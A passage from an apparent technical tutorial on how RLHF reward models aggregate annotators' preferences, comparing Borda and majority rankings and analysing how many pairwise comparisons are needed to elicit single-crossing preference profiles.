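The rewards that fit these labels best are about 1.55 for b, 1.24 for a and 0 for c. With these rewards, b beats a with probability 58% under the Bradley-Terry formula, although three of the five annotators prefer a to b.

### Why pooled labels favour b

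The total in the last column is the response's Borda score, named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed ranking candidates this way in the 18th century. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that Bradley-Terry training on pooled labels ranks responses by Borda score under certain conditions.

The proof is short. If the fitted model predicts fewer wins for y than y actually had, raising y's reward makes the labels more probable. So at the best fit, predicted and actual wins are equal for every response:

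$$\text{Borda}(y) = n\sum_{z \neq y} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(z))}}.$$

Adding n/2 to both sides, as if y had also drawn with itself, makes the right-hand side the same increasing function of r(y) for every response. A higher Borda score therefore means a higher reward. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to Ernst Zermelo, who derived it before Bradley and Terry.

The theorem assumes that every pair appears equally often, that there are enough labels for the proportions to stabilize, and that training can assign any reward to each response. The best fit must also be finite, which a small penalty on large rewards can ensure.

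The first assumption matters because b leads only because all five annotators prefer it to c. If the project had left c out, a would have beaten b by 3 to 2 and received the higher reward. If it had added a near-copy of c that everyone ranks just below c, the scores would have been 12 for b and 9 for a. Halpern and colleagues regard this sensitivity to near-copies as a particular problem for reward modelling, because language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer.

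The Borda score depends on a response's average position, whereas the majority ranking is the median annotator's ranking. In the example, b's average position is 1.6 and a's is 1.8. Annotators far from the middle can shift the average without shifting the median.

The two methods often agree. In the running example, with rankings abc, bac, bca, bca and cba, the Borda scores are 8 for b, 4 for c and 3 for a, which gives the majority ranking. Even when they disagree, the majority's favourite can never have the lowest Borda score, because a response that beats all others wins more than half of its comparisons and the average response wins exactly half.

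Even when a reward model learns the right order, it may not fit the vote shares exactly. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) generalize the earlier argument about the Condorcet cycle. For an exact fit, the reward differences implied by the vote shares (ln 4 for a 4 to 1 vote) must add up to zero around any three responses. In the running example, the differences from a to b, b to c and c back to a add up to −ln 4 + ln 4 + ln 1.5, or about 0.41, so no rewards reproduce all three vote shares.

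### Training on majority labels

To fix this, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, propose replacing the pooled labels on each pair with a single majority label. Training then behaves as if there were one annotator who always sided with the majority. A response's wins are now the number of opponents it beats, known in voting theory as its Copeland score. In the three-and-two example, a beats two opponents, b beats one and c beats none, so the reward ranks them abc.

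The reward model learns the majority ranking whenever one exists, because the Copeland scores of the m responses are then m − 1, m − 2, and so on down to 0. By the median-annotator theorem, a fixed panel with an odd number of annotators and single-crossing preferences therefore yields a reward that ranks responses as the median annotator does.

However, training has no best fit when all the labels agree with one ranking. If the rewards follow that ranking, multiplying them all by ten always makes every label more probable, so the rewards grow without bound. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, therefore ask which rankings allow the training loss to get as close as we like to its lower limit. Here only the majority ranking allows this. A reward that gets any pair wrong has a loss of at least ln 2 on that pair, while rewards in the right order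 can bring the total loss arbitrarily close to zero.

A developer might add a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared rewards. This keeps the rewards finite and preserves their order, but the gaps between them then depend on λ. For the three majority labels in the example, λ = 0.1 gives rewards of about 1.76, 0 and −1.76, and λ = 0.01 gives about 3.39, 0 and −3.39. The next stage of RLHF typically multiplies each response's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. If the strength of that step is set to 1, a's probability relative to b's rises about sixfold with λ = 0.1 and thirtyfold with λ = 0.01, even though the votes are the same. For a given λ, the gap would not change if a had beaten b by 5 to 0 instead of 3 to 2, because the majority label would be the same.

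### One label per pair

Xiao and colleagues also use their theorem to explain why ordinary RLHF has worked so well. They assume that projects collect only one label per pair because labels are expensive. With one label per pair, pooled labels and majority labels are the same, and the reward model recovers the ranking behind the labels if there is one.

That is mathematically correct, but the "majority" on each pair is now the one annotator who labelled it. Suppose a project sends each pair in the three-and-two example to a random annotator. The label for b and c always favours b, but the labels for the other two pairs depend on which annotator is drawn.

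| Preferred in a–b | Preferred in a–c | Probability | Learned ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | 36% | abc |
| b | a | 24% | bac |
| b | c | 16% | bca |
| a | c | 24% | none (the labels form a cycle) |

The reward matches the group's majority ranking only 36% of the time. If one random annotator labelled all three pairs, it would match 60% of the time. Using one annotator for all three pairs is closer to what OpenAI did in its 2022 work on instruction-following models, quoted by Xiao and colleagues, where a labeler ranked four to nine responses to a prompt.

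The explanation also seems weak because reward models learn from many prompts at once. If thousands of prompts pose much the same choice between a, b and c, the model can't memorise each label separately. In the training labels, a beats b about 60% of the time and b beats c every time. These are the pooled proportions, so the model will tend to put b first. One label per pair avoids the Borda ranking only to the extent that the model treats each prompt in isolation, and a reward model that did that would be useless on new prompts. Xiao and colleagues themselves call the agreement with the majority "largely incidental", a by-product of cost constraints.

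### Rewards computed from features

So far, we have assumed that training can set each response's reward independently. A real reward model computes rewards from features of the text, so it can't change one response's reward without affecting others. Ge and colleagues study the simplest version, in which the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features and each annotator also ranks responses by such a sum, with their own weights. They prove that Bradley-Terry training on pooled labels can miss the majority ranking even when some choice of weights would produce it. The trained model can also give one response a higher reward than another when every annotator prefers the other. Single-crossing preferences don't prevent this, because their main counterexample has just two camps of annotators.

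The following example adapts a smaller construction from Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. Two annotators care only about detail, and one cares only about clarity.

| Response | Detail | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| p | 5 | 8 |
| q | 5.01 | 8.01 |
| r | 8 | 4 |
| s | 9 | 2 |

The majority ranking is s, r, q, p, and all three annotators prefer q to p. But the weights that best fit their 18 labels are about −0.07 for detail and −0.19 for clarity, so q gets a lower reward than p. The majority's favourites, s and r, are the least clear responses, and penalising clarity fits the votes on them better than rewarding detail does. The difference between p and q is too small to correct this. A new response that scored 10 on both features would be every annotator's favourite but would get the lowest reward.

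Ge and colleagues prove that training on majority labels recovers the majority ranking if some weights can produce it. If no weights can, any method that uses only majority labels may violate a unanimous preference. Suitable weights exist when the panel has an odd number of annotators and their preferences are single-crossing, because the median annotator holds the majority ranking and, by assumption, ranks by a weighted sum.

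Those weights may have to be very large, however. Hollender and Kraiczy show that capping them can make training misrank a pair of responses even with just one annotator. In their example, one of three responses differs greatly from the other two on a feature that the annotator cares about a little. The other two differ from each other only slightly, mostly because of a feature that the annotator cares about a lot. Training puts nearly all of the limited weight on the feature with the large differences, and so ranks the close pair the wrong way round.

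More flexible reward models can have the same problem. Hollender and Kraiczy construct examples where unanimity fails for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree and for neural networks with bounded weights and one hidden layer of any fixed width. The polynomial rewards also fail to learn the majority ranking. But Hollender and Kraiczy tailor the responses in each example to the size of the model, so the examples don't show how often a large reward model fails on ordinary data.

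Better data can restore unanimity for weighted sums. This happens if the comparisons cover all directions in feature space evenly and all have the same length, and if at least two annotators have different priorities. Even then, a reward model trained on pooled labels can fail to learn the majority ranking.

Dong and colleagues split a reward model's excess loss into a part due to features that fail to distinguish responses and a part due to disagreements that no reward can fit. Finer features reduce the first part but can increase the second by exposing more of these disagreements. In tests on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and comparisons of chatbot answers, the total excess loss was often lowest with an intermediate number of features.

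### Is the majority ranking the right target?

All of this treats departures from the majority ranking as errors, but someone might prefer b in the three-and-two example, because it is first or second on everyone's list while two of the five put a last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda winner as a compromise that no group strongly objects to, and mention the standard complaint that such compromises can be bland.

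One argument for following the majority is that a would beat b in a direct vote whether or not c was in the batch. Majority voting can also be harder to manipulate than Borda scoring. If two of the three people who prefer a falsely rank b last, b's Borda score falls to 5 and a comes first. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that nobody gains by lying when a separate vote settles each choice the model will face. No one has to combine the results into a ranking, so a false vote can't exploit a cycle. A project loses this advantage once it fits a single reward to the votes.

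One objection is that votes don't measure how much people care. Suppose the three annotators with ranking abc value a, b and c at 4, 2 and 0, and the two with ranking bca value b, c and a at 2, 1 and 0. The total values are 12 for a, 10 for b and 2 for c, so the majority ranking matches the ranking by total value and the Borda ranking does not. If the larger group's values are instead 2, 1 and 0 and the smaller group's are 4, 2 and 0, the labels are the same but b leads a by 11 to 6. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons like these, even with unlimited data.

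They illustrate the danger with a hypothetical college-admissions chatbot. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. But students who need the grants lose a great deal if the chatbot stops mentioning them. Switching from pooled to majority labels wouldn't help, because most users prefer answers that leave the grants out.

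Noisy answers do carry some information about strength of feeling, since people who barely care choose less consistently. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) studies how much average value a method can lose in the worst case when annotators answer according to their own Bradley-Terry models. Halpern and colleagues explain the results using a number η, which is larger when answers respond more sharply to differences in value. With one comparison per annotator, the best achievable average value can, for any method, be at least about η/2 times what the method delivers. Maximal lotteries, a voting method that picks the majority's favourite when one response beats all others, match that limit. For the Borda winner, the worst-case ratio is at least about η. So the majority's favourite is a reasonable choice even for someone who cares about average value, at least if they want to guard against the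 worst case.

In the three-and-two example, the same two-person minority loses every vote that splits the group. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, imagines 60% of annotators preferring direct answers and 40% preferring careful caveats, and objects that the trained model will serve only the 60%. Pooling the labels may not fix this. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that averaging can leave a majority dissatisfied and erase rare but important preferences.

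Xiao and colleagues suggest that a model could instead give each of two answers in proportion to how many people prefer it, so a 3 to 2 split would produce the majority's answer 60% of the time. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) also argues for a proportional target. Wojtowicz and colleagues would maximise average welfare while limiting the harm to any person or group, which requires knowing what each annotator prefers and how strongly. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that the majority should always decide in their setting. If the share of one camp rises from 49% to 51%, the majority ranking switches completely, and they think a gradual shift may often be better.

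The pluralist objection is that several answers can be right at once. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, give the example of Malaysia's independence, which some people date to 1957, when Malaya became independent, and others to 1963, when Malaysia was formed. They recruited 20 Malaysians and had three of them rate the same three responses to each of 107 prompts as acceptable or not. On 79% of the prompts, at least two responses were each acceptable to two or more raters.

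That figure can't show that the extra responses reflect distinct cultural viewpoints, though the participants' written reasons sometimes do. The participants accepted 65% of all the responses they rated, and if they had accepted each one independently at random with that probability, about 80% of prompts would pass the same test. The study does show a limit of comparisons. A ranking doesn't show where the acceptable responses end, since someone who ranks 1957 above 1963 may accept both.

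Gârbacea proposes letting the model adapt to each user. For questions of style, such as whether to be direct or add caveats, that seems better than any vote, provided the model can learn what the user wants. But Gârbacea would keep safety limits that apply to everyone. People disagree about those limits too, so somebody still has to choose a rule for combining their preferences.

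## How many comparisons recover every ranking when the annotator order is known?

If annotators' preferences are single-crossing and we know the annotator order, we can work out everyone's ranking without asking most of them anything. For 1,000 annotators and ten responses, 472 comparisons are enough, whereas ranking the responses separately for each annotator could take 22,000.

Knowing the annotator order saves comparisons because, for each pair of responses, one annotator's preference and the crossing point determine everyone else's preference. Ten responses form 45 pairs, and finding 45 crossing points takes far fewer comparisons than finding 1,000 rankings.

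### The rules for asking questions

Most of the results on how many comparisons are needed come from *Preference Elicitation For Single Crossing Domain* (Dey and Misra, 2018). In their model, annotators always answer from a strict ranking, as we have assumed so far. Repeating a question would produce the same answer, so Dey and Misra count each combination of annotator and pair only once. They measure a method by the number of comparisons it needs, in the worst case, to recover the complete profile.

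Exact answers are a strong assumption, since the Bradley-Terry model treats every answer as partly random, but some recent alignment theory also assumes them. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026), each annotator scores responses by a weighted sum of features and always picks the one with the higher score. The data collector in that paper can choose a pair that differs in any direction of feature space, whereas Dey and Misra allow only comparisons among m given responses. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* also notes that anything impossible with informative questions is impossible with less informative ones. For the same reason, a task that requires a certain number of exact answers requires at least as many noisy ones.

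The number of comparisons needed also depends on when annotators are available. With random access, we can ask any annotator any question at any time. With sequential access, annotators arrive one at a time, answer as many questions as we like, and leave for good. A permanent labelling team is closer to random access, and crowdworkers who each do one session are closer to sequential access.

The baseline is to sort the responses separately for each annotator. Ten responses have 3,628,800 possible rankings. Each comparison has two possible answers, so 21 comparisons can distinguish at most 2²¹ = 2,097,152 rankings. Sorting ten responses therefore takes at least 22 comparisons in the worst case, and the best sorting methods need no more than that. For m responses, the number of comparisons per annotator grows in proportion to m log m when m is large, so the total for n annotators is of order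 nm log m.

Single-peaked preferences take fewer comparisons to find. Elkind and colleagues explain that if we know the order in which the responses line up, we can ask an annotator to compare the two at the ends. The less preferred one must come last in that annotator's ranking, so we remove it and repeat. This takes m − 1 comparisons per annotator, or 9,000 in the example. But single-peakedness restricts each ranking separately, so we learn nothing about one annotator's ranking from another's answers. Single-crossing lets the first annotator have any ranking but restricts how the others can differ from it, so the total number of comparisons doesn't have to grow in proportion to the number of annotators.

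### Searching for the crossing points

With random access, Dey and Misra find each crossing point by binary search, which repeatedly halves the part of the line where the point could be. Sorting the responses for annotator 1 first helps, and takes at most 22 comparisons in the example. Suppose annotator 1 prefers x to y, and let k be the position of the last annotator in the line who agrees. At first k could be any number from 1 to 1,000.

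We ask annotator 501 about x and y. If annotator 501 prefers x, so does everyone earlier in the line, and k is at least 501. Otherwise k is at most 500. Either way 500 possibilities remain, and further questions reduce them to at most 250, 125, 63, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and finally 1. That makes ten questions per pair, so the total is

$$22 + 45 \times 10 = 472.$$

Dey and Misra skip the first step and search directly on every pair. Annotator 1's preference is then unknown too, which doubles the possibilities and adds one question per pair, for a total of 495. Both versions need on the order of m² log n questions.

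We can apply the method to the five annotators from the running example. A1 prefers a to b and b to c, so two comparisons are enough to find the ranking abc. The searches then go as follows.

| Pair | Answers, in order | Crossing point |
|---|---|---|
| a or b | A3: b, A2: b | between A1 and A2 |
| a or c | A3: c, A2: a | between A2 and A3 |
| b or c | A3: b, A4: b, A5: c | between A4 and A5 |

The total is nine comparisons. Finding each annotator's ranking separately would take 13 if we always ask about a and b, then b and c, and ask about a and c only when the first two answers don't determine the ranking.

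Adding annotators requires very few extra comparisons. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 annotators adds one comparison per pair of responses, for a total of 517, while sorting the responses separately for each annotator takes twice as many as before, or 44,000. Adding responses increases the total more because the number of pairs grows with the square of m. With 20 responses and 1,000 annotators, binary search takes up to 1,962 comparisons.

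The questions are also spread very unevenly among the annotators. Annotator 501 gets the first question about every pair, 45 in all. (Sorting the responses by that person's preferences instead takes only 22 questions and reduces the total to 449.) The second round goes to at most two people, the third to at most four, and so on, until each of the 45 pairs may go to a different person. Over the ten rounds, at least 756 of the 1,000 annotators are never asked anything, and we infer their rankings entirely from other people's answers. This makes the method fragile, because one wrong answer in the first round can put up to half the annotators on the wrong side of a crossing point.

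### When annotators leave after one session

Binary search has to move back and forth along the annotator order, which is impossible with sequential access. But if annotators arrive in that order, consecutive annotators still have similar rankings, so Dey and Misra use each person's ranking as a first guess for the next.

They do this with insertion sort. They start the new list with the previous annotator's top response, then insert the others one at a time in that annotator's order. Each response starts at the bottom of the new list and moves up until it meets one that the current annotator likes better.

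Suppose we already know that A1's ranking is abc. The remaining annotators then answer as follows.

| Annotator | Previous ranking | Answers, in order | New ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | abc | **b over a**, a over c | bac |
| A3 | bac | b over a, **c over a**, b over c | bca |
| A4 | bca | b over c, c over a | bca |
| A5 | bca | **c over b**, b over a | cba |

The answers in bold differ from the previous annotator's preference, and after each one the inserted response moves up. Each pair can switch only once along the line, so there are at most m(m − 1)/2 of these answers, however many annotators there are. All the other answers confirm the previous annotator's preference. Each insertion produces at most one of them, because the inserted response stops moving once it is compared with a response that the annotator prefers to it. Each annotator after the first therefore gives at most m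 − 1 confirming answers.

In the example with 1,000 annotators, the first sort takes at most 22 comparisons, the confirmations at most 999 × 9 = 8,991, and the switches at most 45. The total is at most 9,058, and nearly all of these comparisons confirm that nothing has changed. In general, the total is of order mn + m². In the example, this method takes less than half as many comparisons as sorting everyone separately, but about 19 times as many as binary search.

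Dey and Misra prove that we can't skip most of the confirmations, because any method needs at least mn/2 comparisons when annotators arrive in order. Suppose the first few people all have the ranking abcd, and one of them leaves without comparing a and b. That person's other answers don't show which of the two they prefer, because a and b are next to each other and both rank above c and d. If everyone who arrives after that person prefers b to a, the person who left could be the last one to prefer a or the first one to prefer b. Both profiles are single-crossing, and we can no longer ask that person which is correct.

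Their proof uses m/2 pairs that don't overlap, such as a with b and c with d, which gives a lower bound of 5,000 comparisons in the example. But the argument also applies to b and c, so every annotator must compare all m − 1 pairs of neighbours. This raises the lower bound to n(m − 1), or 9,000, so insertion sort's guarantee of 9,058 is within 58 comparisons of the best possible.

Suppose instead that we know everyone's place in the line but they arrive in some other order. Dey and Misra then use the ranking of the nearest person who has already answered. A pair can now need more than one switch, because we may approach its crossing point from both sides.

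Suppose annotator 100 prefers x, annotator 200 prefers y, and nobody between them has answered yet. When annotator 130 arrives, we take our first guess from annotator 100, who is nearer. If annotator 130 prefers y instead, that is a switch, and it narrows the gap containing the crossing point from 100 places to 30. Each such switch at least halves the gap, because the new annotator disagrees with the nearer of the two annotators at its ends. With 1,000 annotators, a pair can have at most ten switches: one when we first find people on both sides of the crossing point, and up to nine as the gap shrinks. The total is then at most 9,463 comparisons, and in general it is of order mn + m² log n.

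So having annotators arrive out of order adds only 405 comparisons to the guarantee, and it can help. If the two ends of the line arrive first, then the middle, then the quarters, and so on, the annotators on either side of each new one determine most of that annotator's preferences. Skipping the comparisons whose answers are already determined would bring the total close to that of binary search.

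Insertion sort is also useful with random access, because we can choose to question people in order. The table shows the most comparisons each method could need for ten responses.

| Annotators | Sorting separately | Insertion sort | Binary search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66 | 85 | 112 |
| 5 | 110 | 103 | 157 |
| 10 | 220 | 148 | 202 |
| 100 | 2,200 | 958 | 337 |
| 1,000 | 22,000 | 9,058 | 472 |

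For panels of three to five people, knowing the annotator order therefore saves few or no comparisons in the worst case. Binary search gives the best guarantee only with more than about 20 annotators.

### Can any method beat binary search?

Dey and Misra also looked for a lower bound with random access. They divide the responses into m/2 pairs and consider profiles in which the two responses in each pair are adjacent in every ranking but swap places at some point in the annotator order. These swap points are independent, so finding one doesn't help find the others.

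Suppose someone chooses each answer as we ask, always leaving the longer stretch of the line to search. Each question then removes at most half of the stretch, so each pair takes about log₂ n questions. In the example, five pairs at ten questions each take 50 comparisons. Adding the comparisons needed to find a single ranking gives a lower bound of order m log m + m log n.

Binary search asks about log₂ n questions for each of the m(m − 1)/2 pairs, rather than for only m/2 of them, so the gap between the bounds can be as large as a factor of order m. Some of these questions might be unnecessary, since the crossing points of overlapping pairs depend on each other. For instance, if two neighbours in the line both prefer a to b and b to c, then a and c can't switch between them. Dey's doctoral thesis, *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (2016),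 proves the same bounds for deterministic methods and lists the gap as an open problem.

Dey states in a follow-up paper, *Recognizing and Eliciting Weakly Single Crossing Profiles on Trees*, that any method needs on the order of m² log n comparisons, the same as binary search. The proof counts the possible profiles. Each comparison has two possible answers, so q comparisons can distinguish at most 2^q profiles, and distinguishing N profiles takes at least log₂ N comparisons.

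The idea is sound, but the published count is wrong. Dey takes M different rankings that are single-crossing together, where M = m(m − 1)/2 is the number of pairs, and counts Mⁿ profiles, as if each annotator could have any of the rankings regardless of the others. But when the annotator order is fixed, annotators who share a ranking must be adjacent, and the rankings must appear in the right sequence. The formula would imply that the example needs about 5,500 comparisons, although 472 are enough. Perhaps the base and exponent were swapped, since log₂(n^M) = M log₂ n has the order stated in the theorem.

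A corrected count is not difficult. Swapping neighbours one pair at a time can reverse any ranking in M steps, which gives a sequence of M + 1 rankings. If annotators' rankings follow this sequence along the line, with any number of people at each step, including none, the profile is single-crossing. To specify such a profile, we only have to state how many of the n annotators hold each ranking. The number of ways to do this is

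$$\binom{n+M}{M} \ge \left(1 + \frac{n}{M}\right)^M,$$

so any method needs at least M log₂(1 + n/M) comparisons. In the example M is 45, and this expression gives 205. The exact binomial coefficient is larger and gives 264.

Letting annotator 1 have any of the 10! rankings, and starting the sequence of swaps from there, multiplies the number of profiles by nearly 10! and raises the lower bound slightly, to 286. The best possible method for the example therefore needs between 286 and 449 comparisons. The true minimum is probably well above 286, because this count includes only one of the many possible sequences of swaps from each starting ranking.

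The corrected count shows that no method can beat binary search by more than a constant factor when there are many more annotators than pairs. If n is at least m³, as in the example, then log₂(1 + n/M) is more than a third of log₂ n. When n is closer to m², the lower bound loses its logarithmic factor and leaves some room for improvement. A lower bound of order m² log n can't hold for very small groups. With two annotators, for example, we could sort the responses separately for each, using only about 2m log₂ m comparisons in total.

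## How many comparisons are needed when the annotator order is unknown?

If we know that annotators' preferences are single-crossing but don't know their order, we have to question every annotator, and the number of comparisons grows with n instead of log n. For 1,000 annotators and ten responses, the method described below needs up to about 16,000 comparisons, compared with 472 when we know the order and 22,000 when we sort the responses separately for each annotator.

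The remaining saving comes from the limit on distinct rankings. A single-crossing group can hold at most 46 different rankings of ten responses, so most of the 1,000 annotators must share a ranking with someone else. Recognising a ranking we have already seen takes fewer questions than working out a new one.

### Matching annotators to known rankings

Dey and Misra's method keeps a list of the different rankings found so far, and annotators can arrive in any order. For each new annotator, we do the following.

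1. Ask about a pair of responses that splits the listed rankings as evenly as possible, and set aside the rankings that disagree with the answer. Repeat until only one ranking, the candidate, is left.
2. Ask the annotator about each pair of neighbours in the candidate: first against second, second against third, and so on. If all m − 1 answers agree with the candidate, it is the annotator's ranking.
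3. If any answer disagrees, sort the responses from scratch for this annotator and add the new ranking to the list.

The second step is necessary because the first only rules out rankings already on the list, and the annotator may hold one that isn't there yet.

The first step takes few questions because some pair always splits the list in half. When the listed rankings are in single-crossing order, the two on either side of the middle are different, so they order some pair differently. That pair switches only once, so all the rankings to the left of the middle order it one way and all those to the right order it the other way. We can find this pair without knowing the single-crossing order by counting how the listed rankings split on every pair, which takes computation but no questions. A list of 46 rankings shrinks to at most 23, 12, 6, 3, 2 and then 1, so six questions are enough.

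Suppose the five annotators from the running example arrive in the order A3, A1, A4, A5, A2. Answers in bold contradict the candidate.

| Annotator | List so far | Answers, in order | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3 | empty | b over a, b over c, c over a | bca (new) |
| A1 | bca | b over c, **a over c**, a over b | abc (new) |
| A4 | bca, abc | b over a, b over c, c over a | bca (match) |
| A5 | bca, abc | b over a, **c over b** | cba (new) |
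| A2 | bca, abc, cba | b over a, b over c, **a over c** | bac (new) |

This takes 14 comparisons, one more than sorting for each annotator separately and five more than binary search with a known annotator order. Only A4 repeats an earlier ranking, and with three responses, matching an earlier ranking takes as many comparisons as a full sort.

### Counting the comparisons

For ten responses, a match costs at most six questions to find the candidate and nine to check it. At most 46 annotators need a sort, which takes up to 22 comparisons each. If we also charge every annotator after the first for a search and a check, the total for 1,000 annotators is at most

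$$46 \times 22 + 999 \times (6 + 9) = 15{,}997.$$

The same calculation gives a general bound of order mn + m³ log m questions. The list never has more than m² rankings, so a search takes at most about 2 log₂ m questions. When m is large, that is small next to the m − 1 questions in the check, so searching and checking take on the order of mn questions in total. There are at most about m²/2 sorts, each taking on the order of m log m questions, which adds the m³ log m term.

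Dey and Misra's original paper limits the number of distinct rankings to m(m − 1)/2, one fewer than the limit used here, because it leaves out the ranking at the start of the line. Dey's thesis corrects this error. The correction allows for one more sort, which doesn't change the asymptotic bound.

The m³ log m term matters for small groups. If there are fewer annotators than possible rankings, every annotator might hold a different one, and then every search and check fails and we have to sort anyway. Dey's follow-up paper makes this explicit by writing the second term as min(m², n) · m log m, which is the same order as sorting each annotator's ranking separately when n is below m². The table shows the guarantees for ten responses.

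| Annotators | Order known | Order unknown | Sorting separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 337 | 2,497 | 2,200 |
| 1,000 | 472 | 15,997 | 22,000 |
| 10,000 | 652 | 150,997 | 220,000 |

The list starts to reduce the total number of comparisons at roughly 140 annotators. Beyond that, each extra annotator needs up to 15 comparisons instead of 22, so the overall saving is always less than a third. For a panel of five, sorting each annotator's preferences separately takes fewer comparisons than using single-crossing.

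### How many responses make a match cheaper than a sort?

The saving per annotator also depends on the number of responses. *Lower Bounds for Sorting 16, 17, and 18 Elements* (2022) explains that the Ford–Johnson algorithm is optimal for up to 11 items, so the fewest comparisons that always suffice to sort them are known exactly. For 100 items, counting the possible rankings shows that any method needs at least 525 comparisons in the worst case.

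| Responses | Most distinct rankings | Search | Check | Match in total | Full sort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| 5 | 11 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| 6 | 16 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| 8 | 29 | 5 | 7 | 12 | 16 |
| 10 | 46 | 6 | 9 | 15 | 22 |
| 100 | 4,951 | 13 | 99 | 112 | at least 525 |

By this count, the method saves no comparisons in the worst case when there are fewer than six responses, regardless of the number of annotators. With six responses, it saves one comparison per match. With 100, a match takes about a fifth as many comparisons as a sort, but the method may first have to find thousands of rankings.

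These figures are a little pessimistic. The search sometimes compares two responses that turn out to be neighbours in the candidate, and we don't have to compare them again, which can lower the break-even point somewhat.

Some of the checking is also unnecessary, although Dey and Misra don't use this. Suppose two rankings on the list disagree about several pairs, and a new annotator sides with the first on one of those pairs and with the second on another. The annotator must then be between the two in the order, because otherwise the preference on one of those pairs would switch twice. The annotator therefore shares every preference the two rankings have in common, so we can skip those comparisons.

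The list is full once we have found 46 rankings of ten responses, because no 47th can exist. Six questions then identify any further annotator's ranking without a check. So a group with very varied opinions can need fewer questions per person than a group that agrees about everything.

### Why we can't skip anyone

Suppose all 1,000 annotators have the same ranking of ten responses. If we knew the annotator order, we could discover this with at most 31 comparisons. Sorting the responses for annotator 1 takes at most 22, and checking that annotator 1,000 agrees takes nine more. If the first and last annotators in the order agree about every pair, so does everyone between them.

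Without the order, no method can be certain with fewer than 9,000 comparisons. Suppose every answer so far fits the ranking abcdefghij, but we haven't asked one annotator, Kim, to compare d and e. As before, Kim's other answers can't settle this, because the two responses are neighbours. Kim may have the same ranking as everyone else, or may have d and e reversed. Both profiles are single-crossing, because we can put Kim at the end of the line, where the preference between d and e switches once. If the order were known and Kim were in the middle, the profile with d and e reversed would be impossible.

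The argument works for any annotator and any pair of neighbours, so the lower bounds are the same as when annotators arrive in a known order. Dey and Misra's proof gives mn/2, and counting every pair of neighbours gives n(m − 1), or 9,000. The guarantee of 15,997 comparisons is therefore less than twice the best possible guarantee.

Being able to go back to earlier annotators makes no difference here. Random access helped when the order was known because it allowed binary search. When the order is unknown, we can question annotators in any sequence and still not know whether the next one lies beyond everyone we have heard from.

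Accepting a small risk of error does not help much either. Suppose exactly one of the 9,000 preferences between neighbours is reversed, and each is equally likely to be the exception. A method that skips a tenth of the questions will miss it one time in ten. That mistake would affect only one person's view of one pair, but the bound is high because the task is to recover every ranking exactly.

Dey's follow-up paper shows that knowing how the annotators are arranged helps only if the arrangement has few ends. It studies annotators arranged on a branching tree, where preferences are single-crossing along every path. One such tree is a star, with one annotator in the centre and all the others attached directly to that one. Each outer annotator is at the end of a path and could be the one exception, like Kim. So the number of comparisons needed is at least of order mn, even if we know the whole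 tree and can question annotators in any sequence. Knowing the order saves so much on a line because a line has only two ends.

The list method still works on trees, but finding a candidate is harder because there may be no pair that splits the list in half. For example, the ranking abcdefgh forms a star with four others that each swap one adjacent pair: a and b, c and d, e and f, or g and h. Any question separates at most one of these five rankings from the other four. Dey proves that no ranking in such a tree has more than m − 1 neighbours, and that a search takes on the order of m questions instead of log m. The check already takes that many, so the total has the same order as before.

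For large groups, then, the upper and lower bounds with an unknown order differ only by a constant factor. The conclusion of Dey and Misra's paper mistakenly lists random access with an unknown order as the one unresolved case, and Dey's thesis repeats the error. The paper's theorems settle that case and leave open random access with a known order, as its introduction and table of results state.

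### Comparison with single-peaked preferences

Single-peaked preferences raise a similar problem, because we may not know the underlying order of the responses. *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries* (Conitzer, 2014) shows that once we know one annotator's complete ranking, we can find any other annotator's ranking with at most 4m − 6 comparisons. The total is therefore of order mn, plus the comparisons needed to sort the responses for the first annotator.

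The method first finds the new annotator's favourite, which takes m − 1 comparisons. It then identifies the responses that lie between this favourite and the known annotator's favourite. A response lies between them exactly when each annotator prefers it to the other's favourite, and checking this takes at most m − 2 comparisons. The two annotators must rank the responses in between in opposite orders, so that part of the ranking needs no further comparisons. Inserting the remaining responses one at a time, in the known annotator's order, takes at most 2m − 3 more.

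For ten responses, this guarantee is 34 comparisons per annotator, compared with 22 for an ordinary sort. The average in Conitzer's experiments was about 3m, or 30 for ten responses, so the method also takes more comparisons than sorting in practice. Its guarantee is lower than the count for sorting only from about 35 responses. Dey and Misra's method, which takes 15 comparisons per match, is much better suited to short lists of responses and large groups.

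Conitzer's method can do better when there are many responses. Single-crossing allows up to 4,951 different rankings of 100 responses, so 1,000 annotators might all hold different ones. In that case, Dey and Misra's method isn't guaranteed to use fewer comparisons than sorting the responses separately for each annotator. Conitzer's method doesn't rely on repeated rankings. It needs at most 394 comparisons for each annotator after the first, while sorting needs at least 525.

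Knowing the relevant order also helps less when preferences are single-peaked. If we know how the responses line up, removing one end of the line at a time reduces the number of comparisons for ten responses from 34 per annotator to nine. Nine is the minimum because each annotator could still hold any of 512 rankings, whatever the others think, and distinguishing 512 possibilities takes nine answers. For 1,000 annotators the total is still 9,000, compared with 472 for single-crossing preferences with a known annotator order.

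## How many comparisons are needed if only the majority ranking matters?

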